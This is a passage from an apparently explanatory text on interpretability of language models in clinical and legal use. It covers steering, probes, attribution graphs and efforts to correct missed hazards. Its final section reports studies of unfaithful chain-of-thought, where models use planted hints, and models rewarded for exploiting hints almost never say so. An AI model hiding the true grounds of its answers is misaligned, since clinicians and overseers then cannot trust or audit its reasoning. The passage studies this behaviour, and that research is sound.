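Here v is a vector of length 1, such as the direction of an autoencoder feature, and α is the strength of the push along v. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, steered two small open-weight models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with a feature that responds to mentions of Black patients and, in clinical notes, also to cocaine use and incarceration. They asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, while a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and +9 points. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so these figures show how much the feature can change the models' answers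 but overstate how much race affects their ordinary answers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a much broader test on 11 open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,617 discharge summaries from a US hospital database (though the paper's counts by disease group add up to 9,217). A medical coder had already given each summary its diagnosis codes, and the researchers used the main code to sort the summaries into 17 broad groups from ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Most groups correspond to an organ system, such as the circulatory or respiratory.

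They computed a direction for each group, called a "concept center", by averaging the autoencoder features over the group's summaries, subtracting the average over all other summaries, and converting the difference back into a direction in the model's activations. The groups were readable in every model. At the best layer, a single feature separated a group from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family.

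For the causal test, each model read a summary and chose the patient's disease group from 17 lettered options. The researchers added the direction for the correct group at the last token and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They tried every layer and a range of strengths, kept the combination that worked best on half the summaries, and measured its effect on the other half.

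A search that wide could turn up a push that works for reasons unrelated to disease. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore designed four controls:

- Shuffle the disease labels before looking for directions. If the procedure can find a useful direction for an arbitrary pile of summaries, the result says nothing about disease.
- Add the direction for the wrong group. If that helps too, the model benefits from any push towards medical content.
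- Add random directions of the same strength, to see what a disturbance of that size does by itself.
- Add the direction that most directly raises the correct answer letter. If the group's direction is really this one in disguise, the two should be similar and have the same effect.

The group directions passed the letter control. They were almost at right angles to the letter directions, and adding the letter directions didn't reproduce the effect. The paper gives no results for the shuffled labels, and it reports the wrong-group control only for a later experiment in which models wrote diagnoses in their own words. In that experiment, adding the correct direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more diagnoses in the right group per 100 cases, and adding the wrong direction made the models worse. The gain was clear in one of the three models tested and marginal in the other two.

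The table gives the main results, including the comparison with random directions. "Base" and "pt" mark models without further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Layer steered | Probability of correct letter before steering | Change, in points | Change beyond random directions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 37.6% | +6.85 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 46.5% | +5.15 | +3.3 |
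| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 42.2% | +6.92 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 58.1% | +4.06 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 11.1% | +7.80 | +6.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 9.9% | +0.58 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 44.3% | +1.54 | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 48.3% | +0.57 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 32.1% | +0.15 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 55.3% | +0.14 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 49.6% | +1.93 | +2.5 |

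The evidence for causal use is fairly good in the Qwen family and much weaker in the Gemma family. All 11 changes are positive, but the confidence intervals for Gemma-3-27B-pt and Gemma-3-27B-it include zero. On MedGemma-4B-it, random directions did slightly better than the correct one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suspect the cause is the autoencoder, which came from that model's parent.

The last column can also be misleading. For Gemma-3-27B-pt, the 3.3-point difference is almost entirely due to random directions lowering the probability by 3.2 points, while the correct direction barely raised it.

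In the prompt printed in the paper, 11 of the 17 options pair a disease group with another group's code numbers. Circulatory disease, for example, appears with 460–519, the ICD-9 codes for respiratory disease. If the models saw the prompt in this form, it gave them conflicting information about which letter was right, which makes the size of the effects harder to interpret.

### The most readable layer was not the most influential

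In all five Qwen-family models, steering worked best at a different layer from the one where the disease groups were most readable. The groups were about equally readable through most of the network, but steering worked best roughly 60 to 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B-Base, changing the steering strength moved the probability of the correct letter by 28.3 points at some layers and 2.2 at others, although the groups were almost equally readable at both.

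Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best at the layers where the model is turning its internal result into an answer. That doesn't obviously fit the Gemma models, whose best layers for steering were all in the first third of the network. Whether or not the explanation is right, someone who probes a medical model, picks the layer with the highest AUC and steers only there could easily conclude that the model doesn't use a concept it relies on.

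II-Medical-8B, a medical version of a Qwen model, had information about the disease groups in its activations but normally made almost no use of it when choosing answers in this task. It gave the same letter for about 98% of summaries and was right 6.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% for guessing. Yet its activations separated the disease groups more strongly than those of any other model in the study. In a separate run, steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 6.2% to 13.5%.

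### Could clinicians see the difference?

The same study tested whether the directions predict the quality of free-text answers. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question about bones and joints three times, once with no assigned role, once as a specialist in the right field, and once as a specialist in another field. The researchers measured how active the musculoskeletal direction was while the model wrote each answer, compared with the average of all 17 directions. Before anyone rated the answers, they recorded their predictions that clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher value.

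Two raters, a senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student, compared the answers without knowing which was which. The researchers excluded three cases with questions about specific literature that the model could not look up, which left 228 judgments on 38 cases. Of these judgments, 34 were ties, and the prediction matched 55.7% of the other 194, a rate that chance could explain (p = 0.13). Agreement rose to 66% on the half of the judgments where the activations differed most, and to 76% (38 of 50) on the top quarter.

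That rise is encouraging, but the 76% is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis plan lists splits by type of comparison and by model, but not by the size of the gap. The 50 judgments also aren't independent, since both raters judged the same pairs and each case supplied three pairs. The raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43.

The prediction was right most often, 64.3% of the time, when the choice was between an answer with no role and one in the wrong specialist's role. One rater complained that answers in the wrong role needlessly brought up blood disorders. A simple count of words about bones and joints might have detected the same problem. The prediction was right only 53.3% of the time between the two specialist roles, and 48.4% between the right specialist's role and no role, where both answers presumably stayed on topic.

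### What a group as broad as an organ system can't verify

Vaidyanathan and colleagues had sensible reasons for using broad groups. A model may not have a separate state for each of thousands of diagnosis codes, and the codes contain errors from billing and from copying old records. But the circulatory group includes heart attacks, strokes and varicose veins, so a triage assistant could use the circulatory direction as intended and still give a stroke patient low priority. The group is also too broad to show whether a model has distinguished a heart attack from unstable angina, since both are circulatory.

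The direction also doesn't show what led the model to the group. The model could have reached "circulatory" from a blood test, the patient's age, or the diagnosis in the text. The last is a real possibility in this study because the summaries included the section where the hospital states its diagnosis. Similarly, a well-tested direction for "trade-secret dispute" in a legal model wouldn't show whether the model had detected the missing security measures.

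### Attribution graphs

Checking the grounds of an answer takes an internal trace, which is an account of which internal states led from a given input to a given output. The most detailed traces so far are attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic. Making one involves six steps:

1. Train a substitute model. It replaces most of the original's hard-to-read internal units with features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. The difference is that these features learn to reproduce the computation those units perform, so researchers can follow how one feature affects the next.
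2. Fit the substitute to one prompt. Wherever its numbers differ from the original's, add a correction, so that the final output matches exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret.
3. Compute a weight for every link between an earlier feature s and a later feature t: A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t). Here a(s) is how active s is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of t. If a "high blood pressure" feature has an activity of 2 and the link has a w of 0.3, it contributes 0.6.
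4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and links that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. Group features with similar meanings, such as several that all respond to pregnancy. Researchers did this by hand at first, but Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do it. On simple two-step questions about capitals, it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.
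6. Intervene on the original model. Suppress a group of features there and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer through different steps. Without the corrections, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time on prompts excluding the easiest cases. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two measures gave the same ranking. One layer after a disturbance, the substitute's response was reasonably close to the original's, but the errors grew considerably over many layers.

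### A diagnosis missing from the prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In one prompt, they described a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked the model to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

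The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria", or protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other signs, including these two. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The symptoms also activated features for another possible diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, but more weakly.

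Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became "decreased appetite", a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model used the preeclampsia features to reach its original answer. A crude disturbance might well have changed the answer, but would have been unlikely to produce a symptom that a doctor might ask about next after ruling out preeclampsia.

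Testing the answers alone couldn't have shown this. Testers could delete the pregnancy from the prompt and see the question change, but they wouldn't know whether the model had used a diagnosis to choose the question or had only learned that pregnant women with headaches get asked about their eyesight. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that if the model had merely repeated this association, the graph's links should have run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances". It concludes that the graph can justify "local" trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case.

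That was a textbook case, and three others had mixed results. For a young woman with a fever and a stiff neck, features for meningitis led to a question about a rash. For a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain led to a question about neck stiffness, but features for meningitis symptoms were also active without much reason.

The last patient was a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model's question was about chest pain, a sensible way to tell heart failure from a blocked heart artery. But the features for the artery problem received only weak input from his symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They think the model often combines logical steps with many parallel rules of thumb, some clinically sounder than others.

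### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these examples capture only a small part of what the model was doing. At that rate, a clinic that wanted traces for 500 triage messages would get about 125 useful ones, which might not include the emergencies. A trained analyst usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, so 500 graphs would take 500 to 1,000 hours, not counting time for any interventions.

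One cause of failure is that the original graphs copy the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one part of the text to another, without explaining them. This is a serious gap for multiple-choice questions, which are common in medical tests. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature at the correct option, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. A later article on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, adds attention to the graphs but leaves many questions about it open. The method has also spread beyond Anthropic, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

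A graph is most useful when it reveals a bad reason for an answer and an intervention confirms it. If the hour of a message feeds strongly into "urgent", and suppressing it lowers the urgency, the clinic has found a fault. A graph with no sign of the hour is much weaker evidence that the model ignores it, since the influence could be in the part that pruning removed, in the corrections or in the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a safety audit should only slightly reduce suspicion, because they think there's a significant chance that their method would miss the computation that mattered.

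## Correcting an error once it has been found inside the model

Suppose a patient describes stroke symptoms and a triage assistant recommends a routine appointment, even though a probe on its activations indicates an emergency. The clinic has detected the error, but to correct it inside the model, it must change the activations in a way that fixes this answer without making correct answers wrong. This is harder than detection because the change has to affect a state that the answer depends on, while a probe can detect the emergency from a trace in the activations that has no effect on the answer.

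Steering towards the correct disease group raised the probability of the right letter by 4 to 8 points in the Qwen-family models from the previous section. But the researchers already knew the right answer to each case and steered towards it, which a clinic can't do with a new patient.

### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested correction directly. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged every case.

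Two small open-weight models wrote free-text recommendations for the cases. A program counted a hazard as detected if the recommendation contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations at layer 23 separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

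The researchers tried four ways of getting the models to act on what the probe could read:

- **Concept steering.** Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and a user can overwrite their values. The researchers overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.
- **Autoencoder steering.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen's 28 layers and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held the top 20 at the level typical of detected hazards, or at twice that level.
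- **Steering at layer 22.** They averaged the activations for detected hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, scaled the difference to length 1, and added it to the last token's activation with strength α. They call this activation patching, although it is a form of steering.
- **Steering at layer 23.** They did much the same one layer later, and call the direction a "truthfulness separator vector".

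The last two methods are nearly the same, so the study tests closer to three methods than four. The table shows how each method changed a model's results on the hazards it had missed and on those it had detected. The concept steering results cover only the written cases.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random change: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
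| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none reported |

Concept steering worked best when it switched the hazard concepts off, which should have worsened the results if the model relied on those concepts to spot hazards. Switching off random concepts worked about as well. Almost all the concept values were already close to zero, so the concepts probably contribute little to the model's answers.

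Strong steering at layer 23 worked best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 (56%). The researchers ran out of computing time for a random control at that strength, but at α = 5 a random direction corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, while the chosen direction had a net gain of 10. This is reasonable evidence that the chosen direction has a specific effect. However, the paper gives no steered results for the 256 harmless cases. Steering that makes the model write "call your doctor" more often would increase both detected hazards and false alarms.

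The autoencoder result is the hardest to interpret. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change, but the autoencoder was also poor. It was trained on 62,662 tokens for 16,384 features, fewer than four tokens per feature, and on average 1,455 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder with more training data might isolate hazard features better. The edit may also not have worked as intended, since even random features at full strength changed nothing. Running the same code on a behaviour known to respond to steering could test this.

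*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether steering could correct one type of error in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The errors occurred on medical exam questions that the model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long piece of written reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind. None of the 29 steering set-ups reliably improved the model's accuracy on a test of 1,273 questions. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so the steering code itself worked.

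In three set-ups that Liu examined closely, the steering also changed 38 to 56% of the exam answers, mostly for the worse. Liu argues that this happens because the direction for these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to answer at all. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions did not lower it. A small non-linear network trained to make the correction raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it made 104 correct answers wrong while fixing 140.

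### What the 53-point gap measures

Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's sensitivity of 0.451 from the probe's AUC of 0.982 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. They use this figure to argue for stricter regulatory standards. However, the two numbers measure different things, since AUC covers every cut-off and sensitivity only one. A system with an AUC of 0.982 could easily have a sensitivity of 45% if it flagged a case only when almost certain.

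A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy of 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, the probe would have caught 129 of 144, or 90%. So the like-for-like gap is at least 44 points, and the mismatched subtraction isn't the main problem.

A bigger problem is that the program counted detections by looking for advice addressed to the patient, such as "call your doctor", but the models often wrote things like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Basu and colleagues list this as a limitation and report a sensitivity of 73% for Qwen with a refined program. That reduces the gap by their own calculation to 25 points, and the like-for-like gap to between 17 and 27 points.

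They add that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them, but this seems too generous. The refined program finds 105 detected hazards instead of 65, so roughly half of the 79 "missed" hazards weren't missed. The steering directions came from comparing detected and missed hazards under the old count. They may therefore partly separate cases where the model addressed the patient from cases where it addressed someone else, and some of the corrections could just be changes of pronoun.

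The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on the physicians' labels, while the model got only a prompt asking about "any clinical hazard". Of the 132 hazards in the written cases, 37 concerned privacy or whether patients were taking their prescriptions. A model could detect a privacy problem and reasonably not recommend calling a doctor.

A probe could also score well partly by telling a physician's prose from a patient's, because hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real patient messages. Ranking the cases by source alone would give an AUC of about 0.83. The pneumonia X-rays had the same problem. Basu and colleagues mention the small number of real hazards as a limitation, but not this confound.

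The probe's AUC of 0.982 limits how much the confound could matter. The 400 cases make 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, and at that AUC the probe misranks about 680 of them. A physician wrote both cases in 8,976 pairs. If all the errors fell in those pairs, the AUC on written cases would still be about 0.92, so the source can't explain the probe's success on them. But only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, and if all the errors fell there, the AUC on real messages would be about 0.70, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of message a clinic would receive.

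Even on the written cases, the probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary, since its AUC was already 0.96 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. There is probably a gap between what a probe can detect in this small model and what the model recommends, but it is much smaller than 53 points, and there is little basis for calling what the probe detects "knowledge".

Stronger models show a related gap in their written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1 to 9.1% of cancer-treatment items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision didn't follow it. In many of these items, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but asked for more information instead of choosing.

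### Errors that come from the answer format

If half of the missed hazards disappear when the scoring program improves, some other triage failures in the literature might too. One widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The figure comes from four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. The model had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and was told not to ask questions.

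Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied the evaluation format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On an asthma case, three of five leading models of the time each chose the right lettered option in at most 6 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could answer in their own words. In an early version of the paper, they concluded that the format, rather than the models' ability, drove the failures.

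The researchers reran the original study's cases on six leading models, and the effect reversed. On the four emergency cases, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original prompt, 50% when they replied in free text to a patient-style message, and 21% when they read the same message but had to reply with a letter. The two language models used as judges scored all of the free-text "misses" as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". These answers typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high.

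Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. Each format produces a new answer, so the comparison can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges score it. It does show that an error rate can triple when the format changes, even though the medical facts stay the same.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the format's effect inside three small open-weight models, using 60 cases. At the case description, a probe could detect whether the case was an emergency with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, whichever format followed. At the position where the model chooses its answer letter, the AUC fell to 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 in Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the format matters more where the model produces the answer than where it processes the case. Qwen3-8B still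 chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, so information about urgency must have reached the answer by a route the probe didn't detect.

The multiple-choice format lowered the smaller Gemma model's accuracy from 72% to 55% but raised the larger one's from 72% to 82%. Shuffling which letter stood for which option brought the smaller model's accuracy back to 70%, but intervening on the internal features tied to the format changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

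Before editing a model's activations, it makes sense to check whether the error persists with a different question format and a better scoring method. If it doesn't, the fix takes little work and needs no access to the model's layers. An error that appears only in one format still matters if the clinic uses that format. A triage assistant that must file each message under one of four levels has to choose the right level, even if it would have answered correctly in a paragraph.

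### A correction that worked

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much more successful correction in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (November 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the two-option questions they gave it. When each question came after a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Suppressing a single feature, which they call "refuse and redirect", raised accuracy to 93%.

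The researchers also traced how the refusal feature lowers accuracy. Attention heads, which move information around the text, normally pick out the correct option and pass its letter forward. When the harmful statement was present, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, but the refusal feature, together with features that detect harmful phrases, reduced the heads' attention to that option. Suppressing the refusal feature only where it feeds into some of these heads restored accuracy just as well, which is good evidence for this explanation.

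Under this account, suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option should also have worked, but it didn't do so consistently. Goel and colleagues present the findings as preliminary.

"Correct" also has an odd meaning here, because the repaired model gives the right answer to someone who has just stated a harmful purpose. This problem could also arise in medicine. The researchers found that a feature for users listing their symptoms interacts with the refusal feature in a similar way, which may partly explain why the model sends people to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis. A clinic that suppressed the refusal feature to get franker triage would have to test what else the feature had been preventing.

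### Why the results differ so much

Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer the 129 questions, because it did so whenever the harmful statement was absent. That statement was the known cause of the errors, and it acted mostly through one mechanism, which the intervention switched off. Nobody has shown that Qwen could have given the right recommendation for the hazards it missed. Qwen may have missed some because it didn't know that two drugs interact and others because it treated a real danger as minor, while other misses may have come from the scoring program. Intervening on a single direction is unlikely to fix all of these.

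The choice of features probably matters as well. Basu and colleagues chose the features most associated with hazards, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features that respond to a concept in the input rarely produce it in the output. In two Gemma-2 models, amplifying a feature that responded to the word "primary" did nothing useful, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Amplifying another feature, for hair, produced fluent sentences about hair. Features that drive the output were mostly in the last third of the layers. Features in the middle layers, where Basu and colleagues placed their autoencoder, scored low both on responding to the input and on driving the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times more effective.

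Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, also found that the features with the strongest statistical association aren't the best set to steer with. When they replaced half of the top 100 features with others drawn at random from those ranked around and just below them, some of the new sets worked better.

Two features can respond to the same word but affect a model's answers differently. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green". When the model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature concerned the numerical codes programmers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about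 the code for green.

In one test, a language model was given ten groups of three to five similar features and ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. The score runs from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1, with 0.5 for guessing. Using only the texts that most activate each feature, the model scored 0.457. With information about the output words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, the score improved to 0.355. A name based on what activates a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether changing that feature will change an answer, and the extra information helps only somewhat.

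Better selection might have made the autoencoder experiment succeed, but that isn't certain. Getting a model to mention hair or rename a colour is much easier than getting it to recognise a dangerous prescription. Ming Liu's 29 failures didn't depend on autoencoder features.

### What detection still allows

A clinic that can't correct an answer inside the model can still withhold it. Liu used a probe to score how likely each exam answer was to be correct. Its AUC on the test questions was only 0.61. When the model answered only the 60% of questions with the highest scores, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. A person would then answer the remaining 510 or so of the 1,273 questions, which would include about half of the model's errors, compared with 40% if the questions were picked at random. Liu warns that this method isn't enough as a clinical safeguard on its own. Asking the model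 each question ten times and taking the most common answer reached 72.7% accuracy on all the questions without access to the activations, but required ten times the computation.

Referring cases to a person can work better if the probe is accurate. Basu and colleagues suggest running their probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review. Suppose a clinic gets 200 messages a day, 12 of them hazards, as in the real half of their data. If the probe's overall performance held up on these messages, it would catch about 11 of the 12 hazards and raise at most about 11 false alarms, and a nurse could easily read 22 messages. But if its AUC on real messages were as low as 0.70, it would probably have to flag well over half of the harmless messages to catch as many hazards. The clinic would therefore need to test the probe on its own messages before using it.

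None of these experiments used legal cases, but referral would also suit the trade-secret assistant. If a probe detects "no security measures" and the written assessment doesn't mention the point, a lawyer can check the file. The probe doesn't have to be right every time, and nobody has to know how to change the model's conclusion.

Retraining takes longer but could remove the fault itself. A vendor could collect cases where the probe and the answer disagree, have physicians judge them, and train the model on the results. Basu and colleagues propose similar training but didn't test it. The harm-pressure study is somewhat encouraging because the version of the model without the later stages of training answered all 129 questions correctly even after the harmful statements. Later training may therefore have introduced the problem, or at least brought it out. Retraining also changes the activations,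 so the vendor would have to fit and test the probe again, and rerun the answer tests on cases not used in the training.

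## The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one

A nurse who reviews a flagged message will probably see an explanation of its urgency level and may rely on that explanation when deciding whether to overrule the triage assistant. The explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong about why the assistant chose that level.

A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the output, while a plausible explanation convinces the reader. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew this distinction for language models in 2020, and *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to medical answers from commercial models. Readers judge plausibility by what they already know about the subject, such as strokes or trade secrets. Faithfulness depends on the model's computation, which they can't see, so an explanation can have either property without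 the other.

Suppose a patient writes at 1 a.m. about chest pain and sweating, and the assistant correctly marks the message as urgent.

| Explanation given | What actually raised the urgency | Faithful? | Plausible to a nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chest pain and sweating" | Chest pain and sweating | Yes | Yes |
| "Chest pain and sweating" | The hour of the message | No | Yes |
| "The message arrived at 1 a.m." | The hour of the message | Yes | No |
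| "The patient's surname begins with K" | The hour of the message | No | No |

The top two rows give identical explanations, so the nurse can't tell by reading one whether it is faithful. Only the explanation about the hour would reveal the fault, and she might well dismiss it as a glitch.

A plausible explanation of SaulLM's verdict of "Assault" against Andy could easily be unfaithful. A lawyer would readily accept Andy's bite as the reason, but Bob's shovel did more to raise the score.

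### When a true explanation isn't enough

Suppose the trade-secret assistant finds for the defendant and explains that the plaintiff's whole office shared one password and that visitors could walk through the workshop. Both facts influenced the decision, but the assistant would have found for the plaintiff if the defendant's papers had come from a smaller law firm. Every statement in the explanation is true, but the plaintiff can't learn from it that the size of the defendant's law firm decided the case.

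No explanation can list everything that contributed to an answer. The assistant couldn't have reached any finding without being able to read English, for example, but an explanation doesn't need to mention that. A workable standard is to consider only factors that vary from case to case. An explanation is unfaithful if it omits one of these factors and changing that factor would have reversed the answer while the stated reasons stayed the same. By this standard, the explanation about the password is unfaithful. The standard is hard to meet in close cases, where changing any one of many small factors could have reversed the answer and a short explanation will almost certainly omit some of them.

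An explanation can also be true and complete but unintelligible to its reader. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes might correctly describe how a model reached a diagnosis, but a patient could not understand it well enough to believe or doubt it. A researcher could make the graph readable by pruning it, naming the groups of features and summarising the result in a paragraph, but each step could introduce an error, such as a misleading name like "Lapse Feature".

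### Written reasoning and the hints it leaves out

Most language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the kind of explanation that doctors and lawyers are most likely to see. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

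Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, 39% of the time. Models that were rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Cornish and Rogers then gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This is worrying for medicine, because a shortcut that works on old records is a helpful hint, so a model may use it without mentioning it.

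Young tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, perhaps partly because these hints were blunter than the earlier ones. Models most often acknowledged hints presented as coming from a hacked answer key (79.4%) and least often acknowledged being told that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%). A diagnosis copied forward from a patient's last visit might likewise change a model's answer, often without being acknowledged.

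These rates depend heavily on the judging method. For the professor's hint, one language model acting as judge found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a keyword search backed by three other models found one in 97.3%. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, but the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Clinicians using a product that displays only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

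*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models also justified answers after the fact on ordinary prompts, not just on those with artificially planted hints. The rates varied widely between models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be faithful in other respects. The professor's note might prompt a model to look again at option C and find a good argument for it. The written argument would then have helped to produce the answer, even though it doesn't mention the note. A doctor could still check the argument, but an auditor looking for improper influences would not learn about the note from reading it.

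There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its legal verdicts. In a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz gave open-weight models invented criminal cases. They interrupted an 8-billion-parameter model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured whether it favoured "guilty" or "innocent". In a drug case, the score moved sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity of drugs and the paraphernalia, then back towards neutral after the defendant's innocent explanation for his scales. We would expect these shifts if the reasoning were faithful, but one example can't show how common faithful reasoning is.

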